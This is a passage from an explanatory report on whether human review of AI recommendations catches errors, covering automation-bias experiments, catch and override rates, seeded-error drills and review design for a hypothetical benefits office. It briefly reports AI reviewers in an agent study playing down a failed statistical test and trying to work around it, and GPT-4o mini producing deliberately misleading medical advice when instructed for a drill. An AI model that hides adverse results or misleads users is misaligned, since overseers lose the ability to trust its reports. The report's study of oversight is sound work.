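These averages mix cases with good and bad advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group would have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. So the trained doctors overcame most of the errors but still did far worse than colleagues who got good advice.

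Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken note from a colleague or a faulty lab result will also make more mistakes, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't rule this out because it only compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice. No group received the same wrong advice from a person, and no group worked without advice.

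An older experiment supports the objection. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate, whether it was labelled as human or AI.

A claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit won't care whether the caseworker would also have believed a human colleague, but the answer affects the remedy. If people trust machines in particular too much, a warning about AI might help. If they tend to believe any recommendation already on the file, they need an independent way to check it.

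### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how the stated source of a grade affects teachers' review of it. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one pupil's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. This grade was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could find the fair grade by counting. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system.

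In the harsh version, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the original grade, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap for teachers who thought a colleague had given it. In the lenient version, whether teachers thought the grade came from a colleague or an AI made no statistically significant difference.

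The 22% figure makes the effect of the AI label sound larger than it was. A teacher who left the harsh grade alone would have been 3 points off, so teachers corrected only about half of the error under either label. Most of the failure to correct the grade therefore had nothing to do with AI, which is roughly what Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would predict. But the label did add to it, which suggests that automation bias is real but small in this setting.

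In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the result to people reading strictness as competence. The teachers' ratings fit this only partly, because on average they considered the human grader more able than the AI even in the harsh version, though by a smaller margin. The same account identifies younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the most likely to defer. In the paper, however, Goulas and colleagues warn that the estimates for some of these groups overlap.

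Under both labels, teachers in the study left the lenient grades further from the fair mark than the harsh ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to give a pupil 2 out of 10. The study therefore doesn't support concluding that caseworkers would let wrongful refusals through more often than wrongful payments. The grades also had no consequences for a real pupil, and the checklist made the right answer much easier to find than it is in most reviews.

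### Explanations, and the order in which people see them

An AI's explanation can help reviewers spot a bad recommendation by revealing bad reasoning, but it can also persuade them to agree with the AI. In a Harvard study with 228 evaluators, people agreed with the AI more often when it gave a written rationale.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar problem with citations. Forty-six physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model, and the model raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. When the model's answer came with a citation that appeared to support it, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the physicians themselves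 judged whether a source supported the answer, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may read its source more generously.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. This finding is the usual argument for judging first, but it conflicts with the heart-sound trial. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources whether doctors used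 it for a first or a second opinion. Judging first may well reduce deference in some tasks, but the heart-sound trial shows that it fails when people form a correct judgement and then abandon it.

Some errors are also invisible in a single case, even to a careful reviewer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and found that they followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one. A recruiter who looks at one rejected applicant can find a plausible reason for the rejection, and would have to compare many applicants to see the discrimination.

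### Reviewers who trust the AI too little

Other experiments have found the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own opinions as independent evidence, although the two can overlap. If both are based on the same blurred image, for example, they are worth less together than two opinions based on different tests.

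Reviewers who override a good AI can be wrong more often than right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians assessed images of the ear 1,300 times, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 96% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 32% of the final diagnoses were correct.

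Overall, clinicians corrected 384 of their first diagnoses after receiving the AI's advice and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. Oddly, in 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first answer had agreed with the AI.

How much people rely on AI depends on who they are and what they are doing. In a study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, and relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, contrasts this with its own finding that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The nurses said they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, but they often approved the wrong ones anyway.

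### Why rare errors are harder to catch

At the benefits office, the adviser is wrong on one claim in 25. In the heart-sound trial, the advice was wrong in half of all cases, as it was for the doctors in Pakistan who received altered advice. This difference in error rates changes what a sensible reviewer should do, even one who never gets tired or bored.

Suppose that a caseworker working alone would decide 90% of claims correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. Each claim is either granted or refused.

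1. Of the 400 claims that the adviser gets wrong, the caseworker gets 360 right and so disagrees with the adviser.
2. Of the 9,600 claims that the adviser gets right, the caseworker gets 960 wrong and disagrees there too.
3. They disagree on 1,320 claims in total, and the adviser is wrong in only 360 of them, or 27%.

A caseworker who overrode the adviser at every disagreement would produce 1,000 errors, including the 960 new ones and 40 that both got wrong. Approving everything unread would produce 400 errors. If the adviser were wrong half the time, as in the experiments, the same caseworker would be right in 90% of disagreements and should override every time.

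So deferring to a reliable system is often reasonable, and some of what experiments record as automation bias is people acting sensibly on what they were told. The participants in the heart-sound trial believed that the system was 96% accurate, and if it had been, most of them would have been right to follow it. But deferring also lets through nearly all of the system's rare errors. To catch them without creating new ones, a caseworker has to treat a disagreement with the system as a reason to look for more evidence, which takes time.

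Reviewers also find it hard to stay attentive when an AI is rarely wrong, because after months of correct recommendations they learn that careful reading is usually wasted effort. Psychologists have long known that people searching for something, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Schlicker and colleagues note that detecting a malfunction takes sustained vigilance, which is especially demanding after a system has worked flawlessly.

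Reviewers who miss errors also overestimate the system's accuracy. If ten caseworkers share the office's claims, each handles 1,000 a month, of which about 40 have a wrong recommendation. A caseworker who catches 10% of these errors notices four, so the adviser seems to be right 99.6% of the time, which gives the caseworker a good reason to check even less. The caseworker won't learn otherwise unless a claimant appeals or someone audits the files.

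The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when they viewed AI more favourably, and also when a correction took extra effort. An override log like the one the UK regulator wants adds this kind of effort.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with advice from an AI. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. Under a time limit, the experts abandoned correct judgements just as often, but their estimates were further off when they did.

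### Planted errors and real ones

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, examines in detail the study that produced the best-known figures on automation bias. In that study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but there was no AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

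The table applies the catch rates from these experiments to the office's 400 errors. It is only an illustration, because there is no reason to expect any of these rates to hold for benefit claims.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Right answers despite wrong advice | Equivalent at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 12 of 50 | 20% | 79 of 400 caught |
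| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 12 of 50 | 46% | 182 of 400 caught |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 10 of 10 | 58% | 233 of 400 caught |
| Qazi and colleagues, estimated | 3 of 6 | about 62% | about 247 of 400 caught |

Part of the spread comes from the number of possible answers in each task. Heart sounds were either normal or abnormal, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation was automatically right. The mammogram scale has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

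Laboratory results can understate or overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work. Reviewers may do worse in the laboratory because researchers choose plausible errors, build up trust in the AI first, and leave participants unable to examine the patient, check earlier records or ask a colleague. But participants also know that someone is studying them, and they work for only an hour or two without the usual interruptions. They also see far more errors than they would at work, which should help keep them alert.

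The overall loss of accuracy in such a trial poorly predicts the loss elsewhere, because it depends on how many errors the researchers planted. Qazi and colleagues found a loss of 14 points when half of the advice was wrong, which works out at about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. At that rate, the same doctors would have lost about one point overall if only 4% of the advice had been wrong.

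*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without help from a real AI model that made its own mistakes. Across 5,264 assisted observations, 477 diagnoses (9.1%) changed from wrong to right, and only 32 (0.6%) became less accurate. In 12 of those 32, the pathologist had clearly adopted a wrong answer from the AI.

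This reflects well on the model, but it doesn't show that the pathologists were good at catching its errors. A system that is rarely wrong may do little harm even if nobody checks it. At the benefits office, caseworkers who approved everything would let through errors in 4% of claims, and someone who looked only at the final decisions might be satisfied with 96% accuracy. To measure the catch rate, a researcher has to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, and a small study of real use usually has too few of them.

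### Checkpoints that stopped bad research

The most favourable evidence for human approval comes from a different kind of work, small social science projects. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents choose a question, analyse one of four datasets and draft a paper. In one version the agents ran everything. In the other, a human researcher had to approve the question, the method and the publication, and fixed code handled the data and statistics instead of code the AI wrote as it went along.

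Three experts then judged the results. Of the 100 projects that the AI ran alone, 72 had at least one critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that didn't match the analysis. With the checkpoints and the fixed code, 16 of 100 did.

This comparison changed two things at once, so the researchers ran 80 more projects to separate their effects. Adding human checkpoints reduced failures from 35% to 20% with the fixed code in place, and from 70% to 45% without it. Each percentage is based on only 20 projects, so the reductions amount to three and five projects.

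The definition of failure also makes the checkpoints look more effective. Zhu and colleagues counted a human's refusal to approve a flawed project as a success, because the purpose was to keep bad research from coming out. That is a fair way to measure containment, but a person who refused every project would have had a failure rate of zero. A benefits office can't use this standard, because somebody still has to decide the claim after a caseworker rejects the recommendation.

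In the version with checkpoints, the experts found that 35 of the 100 projects lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 projects counted as failures of any kind. If the experts applied the same standard in both counts, the human checkpoints must have stopped at least 19 of those 35, which gives a rough catch rate of more than half.

One of the stopped projects studied how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. The method assumed that people with and without the insurance had followed similar trends before the scheme began. A statistical test showed that they had not. The AI reviewers saw the result but at first played it down, and early drafts included attempts to work around it. The human researcher refused to approve the paper.

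That person had several advantages over a typical caseworker. The fixed code had run the relevant test, so they could see the evidence of the problem. More than a third of the projects had a serious flaw, so suspicion was worthwhile. Refusing was an ordinary outcome and harmed nobody. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long reviewers spent at each checkpoint or how often two people would have disagreed, so we can't tell which of these advantages mattered most.

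### Losing the skill to review

All of these experiments tested people who had learned their job without the AI. Reviewers who work with it for years may get worse at spotting its mistakes, because they no longer practise the task themselves.

The evidence most often cited for this is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could turn into cancer. According to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, the study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI afterwards.

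This observational study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. In the second period, the patients may have been different or the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed that made growths harder to find or less common.

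eWeek reports that researchers call the effect automation bias, but the term doesn't fit well. Someone with automation bias follows a recommendation that is in front of them. These doctors did worse when there was no recommendation at all, which could come from lost skill, lost concentration, or the habit of waiting for the AI to highlight something.

Even so, the concern is plausible and has a precedent in the Air France crash, where pilots with little practice at manual flying had to take over in an emergency. Making people judge first didn't improve accuracy in the trial by Schlicker and colleagues. They suggest it may still help to preserve people's skills, but their experiment was far too short to test this.

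People learn to decide benefit claims by deciding them. The first caseworkers to use the AI adviser will remember which employers issue confusing payslips and which questions bring out a missing fact. Those hired later may only ever have approved or rejected recommendations. If the office measured its catch rate once, with its experienced staff, the figure could be too optimistic within a few years, even if the adviser did not change.

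## How to build a review step that changes outcomes

A review step reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. For one reviewer who approves or overrides each recommendation, the total is:

Wrong decisions after review = N·e·(1−d) + N·(1−e)·h

N is the number of cases, and e is the base rate of errors, the share of the AI adviser's recommendations that are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and changes a share h of the correct ones (the rate of wrongful overrides). N·e·(1−d) is the number of the adviser's errors that get past the reviewer, and N·(1−e)·h is the number of errors that the reviewer creates. The formula assumes that each case has only two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a benefit, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision.

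Suppose the caseworkers at the benefits office catch half of the adviser's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct recommendations:

- 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 200 errors pass.
- 10,000 × 0.96 × 0.02 = 192 errors are new.

Review spares claimants only eight wrong decisions a month, reducing the total from 400 to 392. Yet these caseworkers leave 98% of good recommendations alone, and their catch rate of 50% would be respectable compared with the results of the experiments with doctors.

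### When review helps

Review prevents N·e·d errors and creates N·(1−e)·h, so it helps only if d/h is greater than (1−e)/e. At the benefits office, (1−e)/e is 24, so a caseworker has to be more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Caseworkers in the example are 25 times as likely. If h rose from 2% to 2.1%, the office would make fewer mistakes by approving everything unread.

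This condition is harder to meet when the adviser is more accurate. If the vendor halved the error rate to 2%, the ratio would have to exceed 49. The same caseworkers would then miss 100 errors and create 196, leaving 296, while approving everything would leave only 200. Claimants would still be better off than before the upgrade, but the review step would now create more errors than it corrected, so an office that upgrades its adviser has to test its reviewers again.

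Under the formula, cutting the office's wrongful override rate (h) by one percentage point prevents 96 errors a month, while raising its catch rate (d) by one point prevents four. Training that only makes caseworkers more suspicious can therefore increase total errors. If it raised d from 50% to 60% and h from 2% to 3%, it would prevent 40 errors a month and add 96.

This approach treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. An office that considers wrongful refusals worse can apply the formula separately to each kind of recommendation and give refusals more weight.

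### Why the override rate misleads

Managers often look at the override rate because the software records it automatically. In the example, caseworkers override 200 wrong recommendations and 192 correct ones, so they find half of the adviser's errors and only 51% of their overrides are right. But they override 3.9% of all claims and the adviser is wrong on 4%, so a manager comparing the two rates might wrongly conclude that caseworkers are finding nearly all of its errors.

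The table applies the formula to several imaginary groups of caseworkers.

| Caseworkers | d | h | Overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | none made | 400 |
| The example | 50% | 2% | 392 | 51% | 392 |
| Override only clear errors | 25% | 0.5% | 148 | 68% | 348 |
| Catch most errors | 80% | 1% | 416 | 77% | 176 |
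| Never make a mistake | 100% | 0% | 400 | 100% | 0 |
| Override only correct advice | 0% | 4.2% | 400 | 0% | 800 |

The last two groups have the same override rate, but one leaves no errors and the other doubles the number of errors. Caseworkers who override only clear errors catch half as many errors as the caseworkers in the example, but still leave fewer wrong decisions.

The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a high approval rate may come from a strong model or from review that is only a formality.

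Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't reliably show whether they caught the errors either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects.

### Measuring the catch rate

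The office can find out whether review helps without knowing d or h. The number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones is the net number of errors that review has prevented. So the office only needs to decide the overridden claims again, carefully and from the original documents, and check whether more than half of the overrides were right. Deciding 392 claims a month again at ten minutes each takes about 65 hours. The office would need roughly two years of data to distinguish a reduction of eight errors a month from chance, but a reduction that small would hardly justify the caseworkers' time.

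This check doesn't cover the 200 errors that caseworkers approved. To estimate how many such errors there are, the office can place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among real cases. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection. According to EDPS, the system inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The feedback is meant to keep screeners alert as well as to measure their performance.

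Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose drills for people who use AI advice and compare them to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. Someone secretly adds a mistake to the AI's output and watches whether the user rejects it. The organisation has to choose mistakes that are neither obvious nor trivial, assess the risk beforehand, and check afterwards that nobody acted on the false advice. A language model can produce the mistakes. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to mislead the user, it gave the wrong heart condition for a textbook symptom, with a short and plausible explanation.

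Drills in live work are the most realistic but also the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend them when the risk is too high, and would keep them out of nuclear command. The benefits office can run drills more safely if it takes closed claims whose right answer it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them in with the live ones. If a caseworker misses the error, the system blocks the letter, so no claimant is harmed.

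With 100 seeded errors a month, a measured catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. That is precise enough to assess the whole office but not individual caseworkers. A caseworker who catches five out of ten seeded errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Which errors the office seeds matters more than how many. A letter with the wrong claimant's name is easy to spot, so using it would make reviewers look better than they are. Errors found on appeal are more realistic, but they overrepresent wrongful refusals because few people appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received. The office also can't seed kinds of error it hasn't thought of.

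A *blind second decision* can reveal those. Another caseworker decides the claim from the original documents without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. The EDPS contrasts this parallel method with the sequential one, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. The sequential method leaves more room for reflection, but the first judgement can bias the second.

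Second deciders make mistakes too, so many of their disagreements with a reliable adviser will be their own errors. Someone has to resolve each disagreement before the office counts it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, needed reliable answers for 188 debt cases, so they had three trained law students judge every file separately, at an average of 14 minutes each, and took the majority view. Before the vote, agreement between the students ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the legal requirement. Having three people judge every file is too much work for 10,000 claims a month, so the office would have to do it on a sample.

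Seeded errors and blind decisions measure d better than they measure h. If h is 2%, 100 seeded claims with correct recommendations would produce about two overrides, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Re-deciding the real overrides gives a much better estimate because it draws on all 9,600 correct recommendations.

### Minutes per case

Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 claims a month takes 1,667 hours. The caseworkers in the example would spend 208 of those hours for each net error they prevent. Caseworkers who caught 80% of errors and wrongly changed only 1% of correct recommendations would prevent a net 224 errors in the same time, or one every seven and a half hours. Caseworkers need time to review claims, but how many errors they prevent also depends on what they can do in that time.

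The Los Angeles Superior Court is an example of review with too little time. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors there, and most debtors never respond. The company can then ask for a *default judgment*, a ruling in its favour without a contested hearing. The court gets as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases. According to Worledge and colleagues, its research attorneys have to check more than a dozen requirements for each request and spend an average of four minutes on it. The case files in the study averaged about 55 pages.

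Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% should have resulted in a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, though six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

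When Worledge and colleagues gave law students up to ten minutes per case and no AI, the students correctly rejected eight of 11 requests with such defects. The students also had a checklist and recent training, and they knew they were being studied, so the result can't be credited to the extra time alone.

The designers of a review step also choose what happens when the time runs out. In the study, the software marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied after ten minutes, which amounts to approval by default. A benefits office should instead keep a claim open until a caseworker answers. Otherwise, when caseworkers fall behind, the software will record approvals they never gave.

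Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum "review budget" for safety-critical decisions and suggest tracking the average review time alongside the catch rate for seeded errors. The average alone doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. An average of ten minutes could mean ten minutes on every claim, or an hour on a few difficult ones and a glance at the rest.

Reviewers may do better to spend more effort on some cases than on others. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with relevant expertise to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline grades or search for the kinds of mistake they expected from the AI. These are participants' impressions, and the study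 didn't measure whether the methods they preferred caught more errors. But a reviewer who finds the work pointless is unlikely to keep doing it carefully for years. The later question on how to divide the work covers which claims should get the most attention.

### Evidence from the file

A caseworker who sees only the adviser's summary can judge whether it sounds reasonable, but not whether it is true. If the summary gives a claimant's monthly income as £1,400, the caseworker can't tell whether the payslip shows £1,400 or £140.

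Worledge and colleagues built their Default Assistant around this problem. For each legal requirement, the software finds the relevant pages, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out the quotes and tables that bear on it. A separate program then searches the original documents for each quote and table and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check, with links to the remaining quotes. The reviewer can click on a quote to see it highlighted on the scanned page. This process prevents the model from relying on an invented quote, though it can still choose the wrong quote or overlook a page that contradicts it.

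In a controlled trial, 66 law students reviewed debt cases with or without the assistant. Each group produced 204 case reviews. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and spent 25.9% less time on it. They benefited most where they had to search a long file for one fact. Errors fell by 62% in finding the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off, and by 47% in finding the date of the last payment. When the task was mainly to compare the amounts in two documents, errors fell by only 5%.

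That last requirement shows how wrongful rejections can cancel out a better catch rate. Students with the assistant rejected 17 of the 18 requests that failed the requirement, compared with 11 for those without it. They also rejected slightly more of the 186 valid ones, so their accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%. (These are errors in the companies' filings, not in the AI's recommendations, but the arithmetic is the same.)

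The 5.3-point difference is between students who had the assistant and students who didn't. The benefits office already has an AI adviser, so it needs to know what the reviewer adds to it. The published accuracies, averaged over the seven requirements, are about 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for students using it. Review removed roughly one error in seven, but this difference was not statistically significant.

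These figures also give a rough estimate of h. According to Worledge and colleagues, users caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which should have prevented at least 3.6 errors per 100 judgements, but the net reduction was only about one. So the students must have changed at least 2.6 correct recommendations per 100 judgements, which puts h at about 3% or more. Their review still reduced errors slightly because the assistant was wrong about 7% of the time. At the benefits office, where the error rate is 4%, reviewers with d = 50% and h = 3% would leave 488 wrong decisions, 88 more than if they had approved everything.

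The students were new to the work and used the assistant for one session. Experienced staff might make fewer wrongful overrides, or they might come to trust the assistant too much. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which should provide more evidence on both possibilities.

The trial also had no group that saw recommendations without quotes, so we can't tell how much the quotes contributed. In the experiment with medical citations described earlier, doctors resisted wrong advice less often when a source appeared to support it. The two results are compatible because a quote from the claimant's payslip takes seconds to check and usually settles the question, while a medical paper takes much longer to read and may only look relevant.

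Good access to evidence doesn't help a reviewer who checks the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people tended to run generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. The caseworker's screen could list the facts the claim depends on, each with a link to the document that proves it. It should also list any missing documents, such as a payslip that nobody scanned, because quotes can't reveal them.

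### When to show the recommendation

EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, at least when the task isn't urgent. Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound trial, but an experiment described by Columbia DBMI, in which nearly 800 people used an AI dermatology tool, supports it. Doctors generally resisted wrong advice well, but they deferred particularly strongly when they saw the AI's written explanation before forming a view. Laypeople were more easily misled. A fluent explanation raised their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Medical students also deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, so judging first may matter most for new caseworkers.

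Judging first takes a lot of the caseworker's time, because they have to do the whole job before the adviser contributes anything. But the office would then have each caseworker's answer before and after the recommendation, and could count how often they dropped a right answer or corrected a wrong one. It could have caseworkers judge first on a small share of claims. On the rest, it could show them the quotes from the file first, with the recommendation and its explanation one click away.

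### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Another approach is to warn reviewers when a recommendation looks unreliable. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial described earlier. This time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1, and all 72 doctors received deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

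One group also received a *nudge*, a change in how the screen presents a choice without limiting what people can choose. These doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. They also saw a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both calculated from the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was to turn red if that average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only at 100%, and orange in between.

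Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the nudge group 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true effect could be small. If the nudge made no difference on the three sound recommendations, it must have added about 15 points on the flawed ones.

This result is encouraging, and a traffic light takes almost no time to read. But the score combines all six cases, so it doesn't separate errors caught from good advice wrongly rejected, and the formula needs a number for each. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together.

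The planted errors may have made the warning look better than it would be in practice. One of the three models in the registered plan was GPT-5.1, which rated altered versions of ChatGPT's own advice. It had a fair chance of detecting a mistake that it would not have made itself. When the mistake is ChatGPT's own, a closely related model may well make it too and give the wrong answer a confident rating. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then make the reviewer less careful than they would be with no light.

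Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the result is also weak evidence about an office where 4% are. Before relying on a traffic light, the office would have to test it on its own adviser's real errors and count how often reviewers overrode correct recommendations as well as how often they caught wrong ones.

### Power to refuse

The screen has to let a caseworker stop a recommendation, and the rest of the organisation has to accept that decision. The UK's 2020 exam grading shows what happens when reviewers lack this power. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

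Caseworkers should also have a third option besides approving or overriding a recommendation. Without one, a caseworker who suspects an error but can't prove it has to let a possible mistake through or overturn what may be a correct recommendation. An "unclear" button would hold the claim while the caseworker asks for the missing document. The law students who judged the 188 debt cases had such an option and used it for only 11 of about 8,400 judgements. That is some evidence against the worry managers may have that people would use it to avoid difficult decisions, though the students had more time than most caseworkers get.

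Stopping one claim is not enough for some faults, such as when the adviser keeps misreading the same employer's payslips. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting thresholds in advance at which an organisation stops using a system or returns to an earlier version. At the office, a senior caseworker could have the power to suspend recommendations for claims with those payslips until the vendor fixes the problem.

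### A reason for each decision

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that operators justify consequential decisions in their own words and that interfaces make checking easier than accepting. An override log gives reviewers an incentive to approve, because only overrides require a reason. Requiring a reason for approvals too would remove that incentive, but at one minute per claim it would take the office another 167 hours a month. The office could instead ask for a reason for every override and for a random tenth of approvals, which would take about 23 hours a month.

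The reason has to be something another person can check, such as "The March payslip on page 12 puts her income under the limit." Writing that requires opening page 12, while "I agree with the recommendation" could be written about any claim. A menu of standard reasons would be quicker, but a caseworker could choose from it without opening the file. No trial described here tests whether written reasons raise the catch rate, so the office should try them with seeded errors before making them permanent.

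### Protection for people who disagree

The EDPS notes that reviewers may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to be right. Wrongly overriding a recommendation is riskier for a caseworker than wrongly approving one, because the mistake is visible and the caseworker's alone. In Poland's employment offices, the local managers who discouraged changes also feared scrutiny from higher authorities, so protecting only the frontline staff would not have been enough.

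Reviewers may also follow their employer's interests without being told to. In the European Commission's experiments on hiring and lending, the 1,400 professionals who took part tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. If a benefits office praises teams for low spending, it should expect its caseworkers to check recommended payments more closely than recommended refusals.

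The office can reduce these pressures by judging an override on the evidence in the file when it was made. A caseworker who spotted a real contradiction between two documents did the job properly, even if the claimant later explained it and the adviser turned out to be right. Managers should not set a maximum or minimum override rate, because caseworkers would learn to let errors through to stay under a maximum or overturn correct recommendations to reach a minimum.

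Seeded errors can undo this protection if managers use them to catch people out. Hunter and colleagues warn that these drills may make staff anxious, push them to reject good advice, or lead them to use unmonitored AI tools instead. They recommend explaining the purpose after each drill and first giving anyone who misses an error a warning, with training only if the problem continues. If many people miss an error, the researchers suggest looking for the cause in the organisation and considering whether to add safeguards, redesign the decision or even withdraw the AI. For example, if eight of the office's ten caseworkers miss the same seeded payslip, a manager should check whether the screen shows the payslip before sending anyone for training.

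## What an audit record must hold and how to protect it

Suppose a claimant appeals six months after the benefits office refused her claim. The caseworker has decided about 6,000 other claims since then and won't remember hers. The vendor may have updated the AI adviser, so running the claim again could produce a different recommendation. Whoever hears the appeal has to rely on the audit record.

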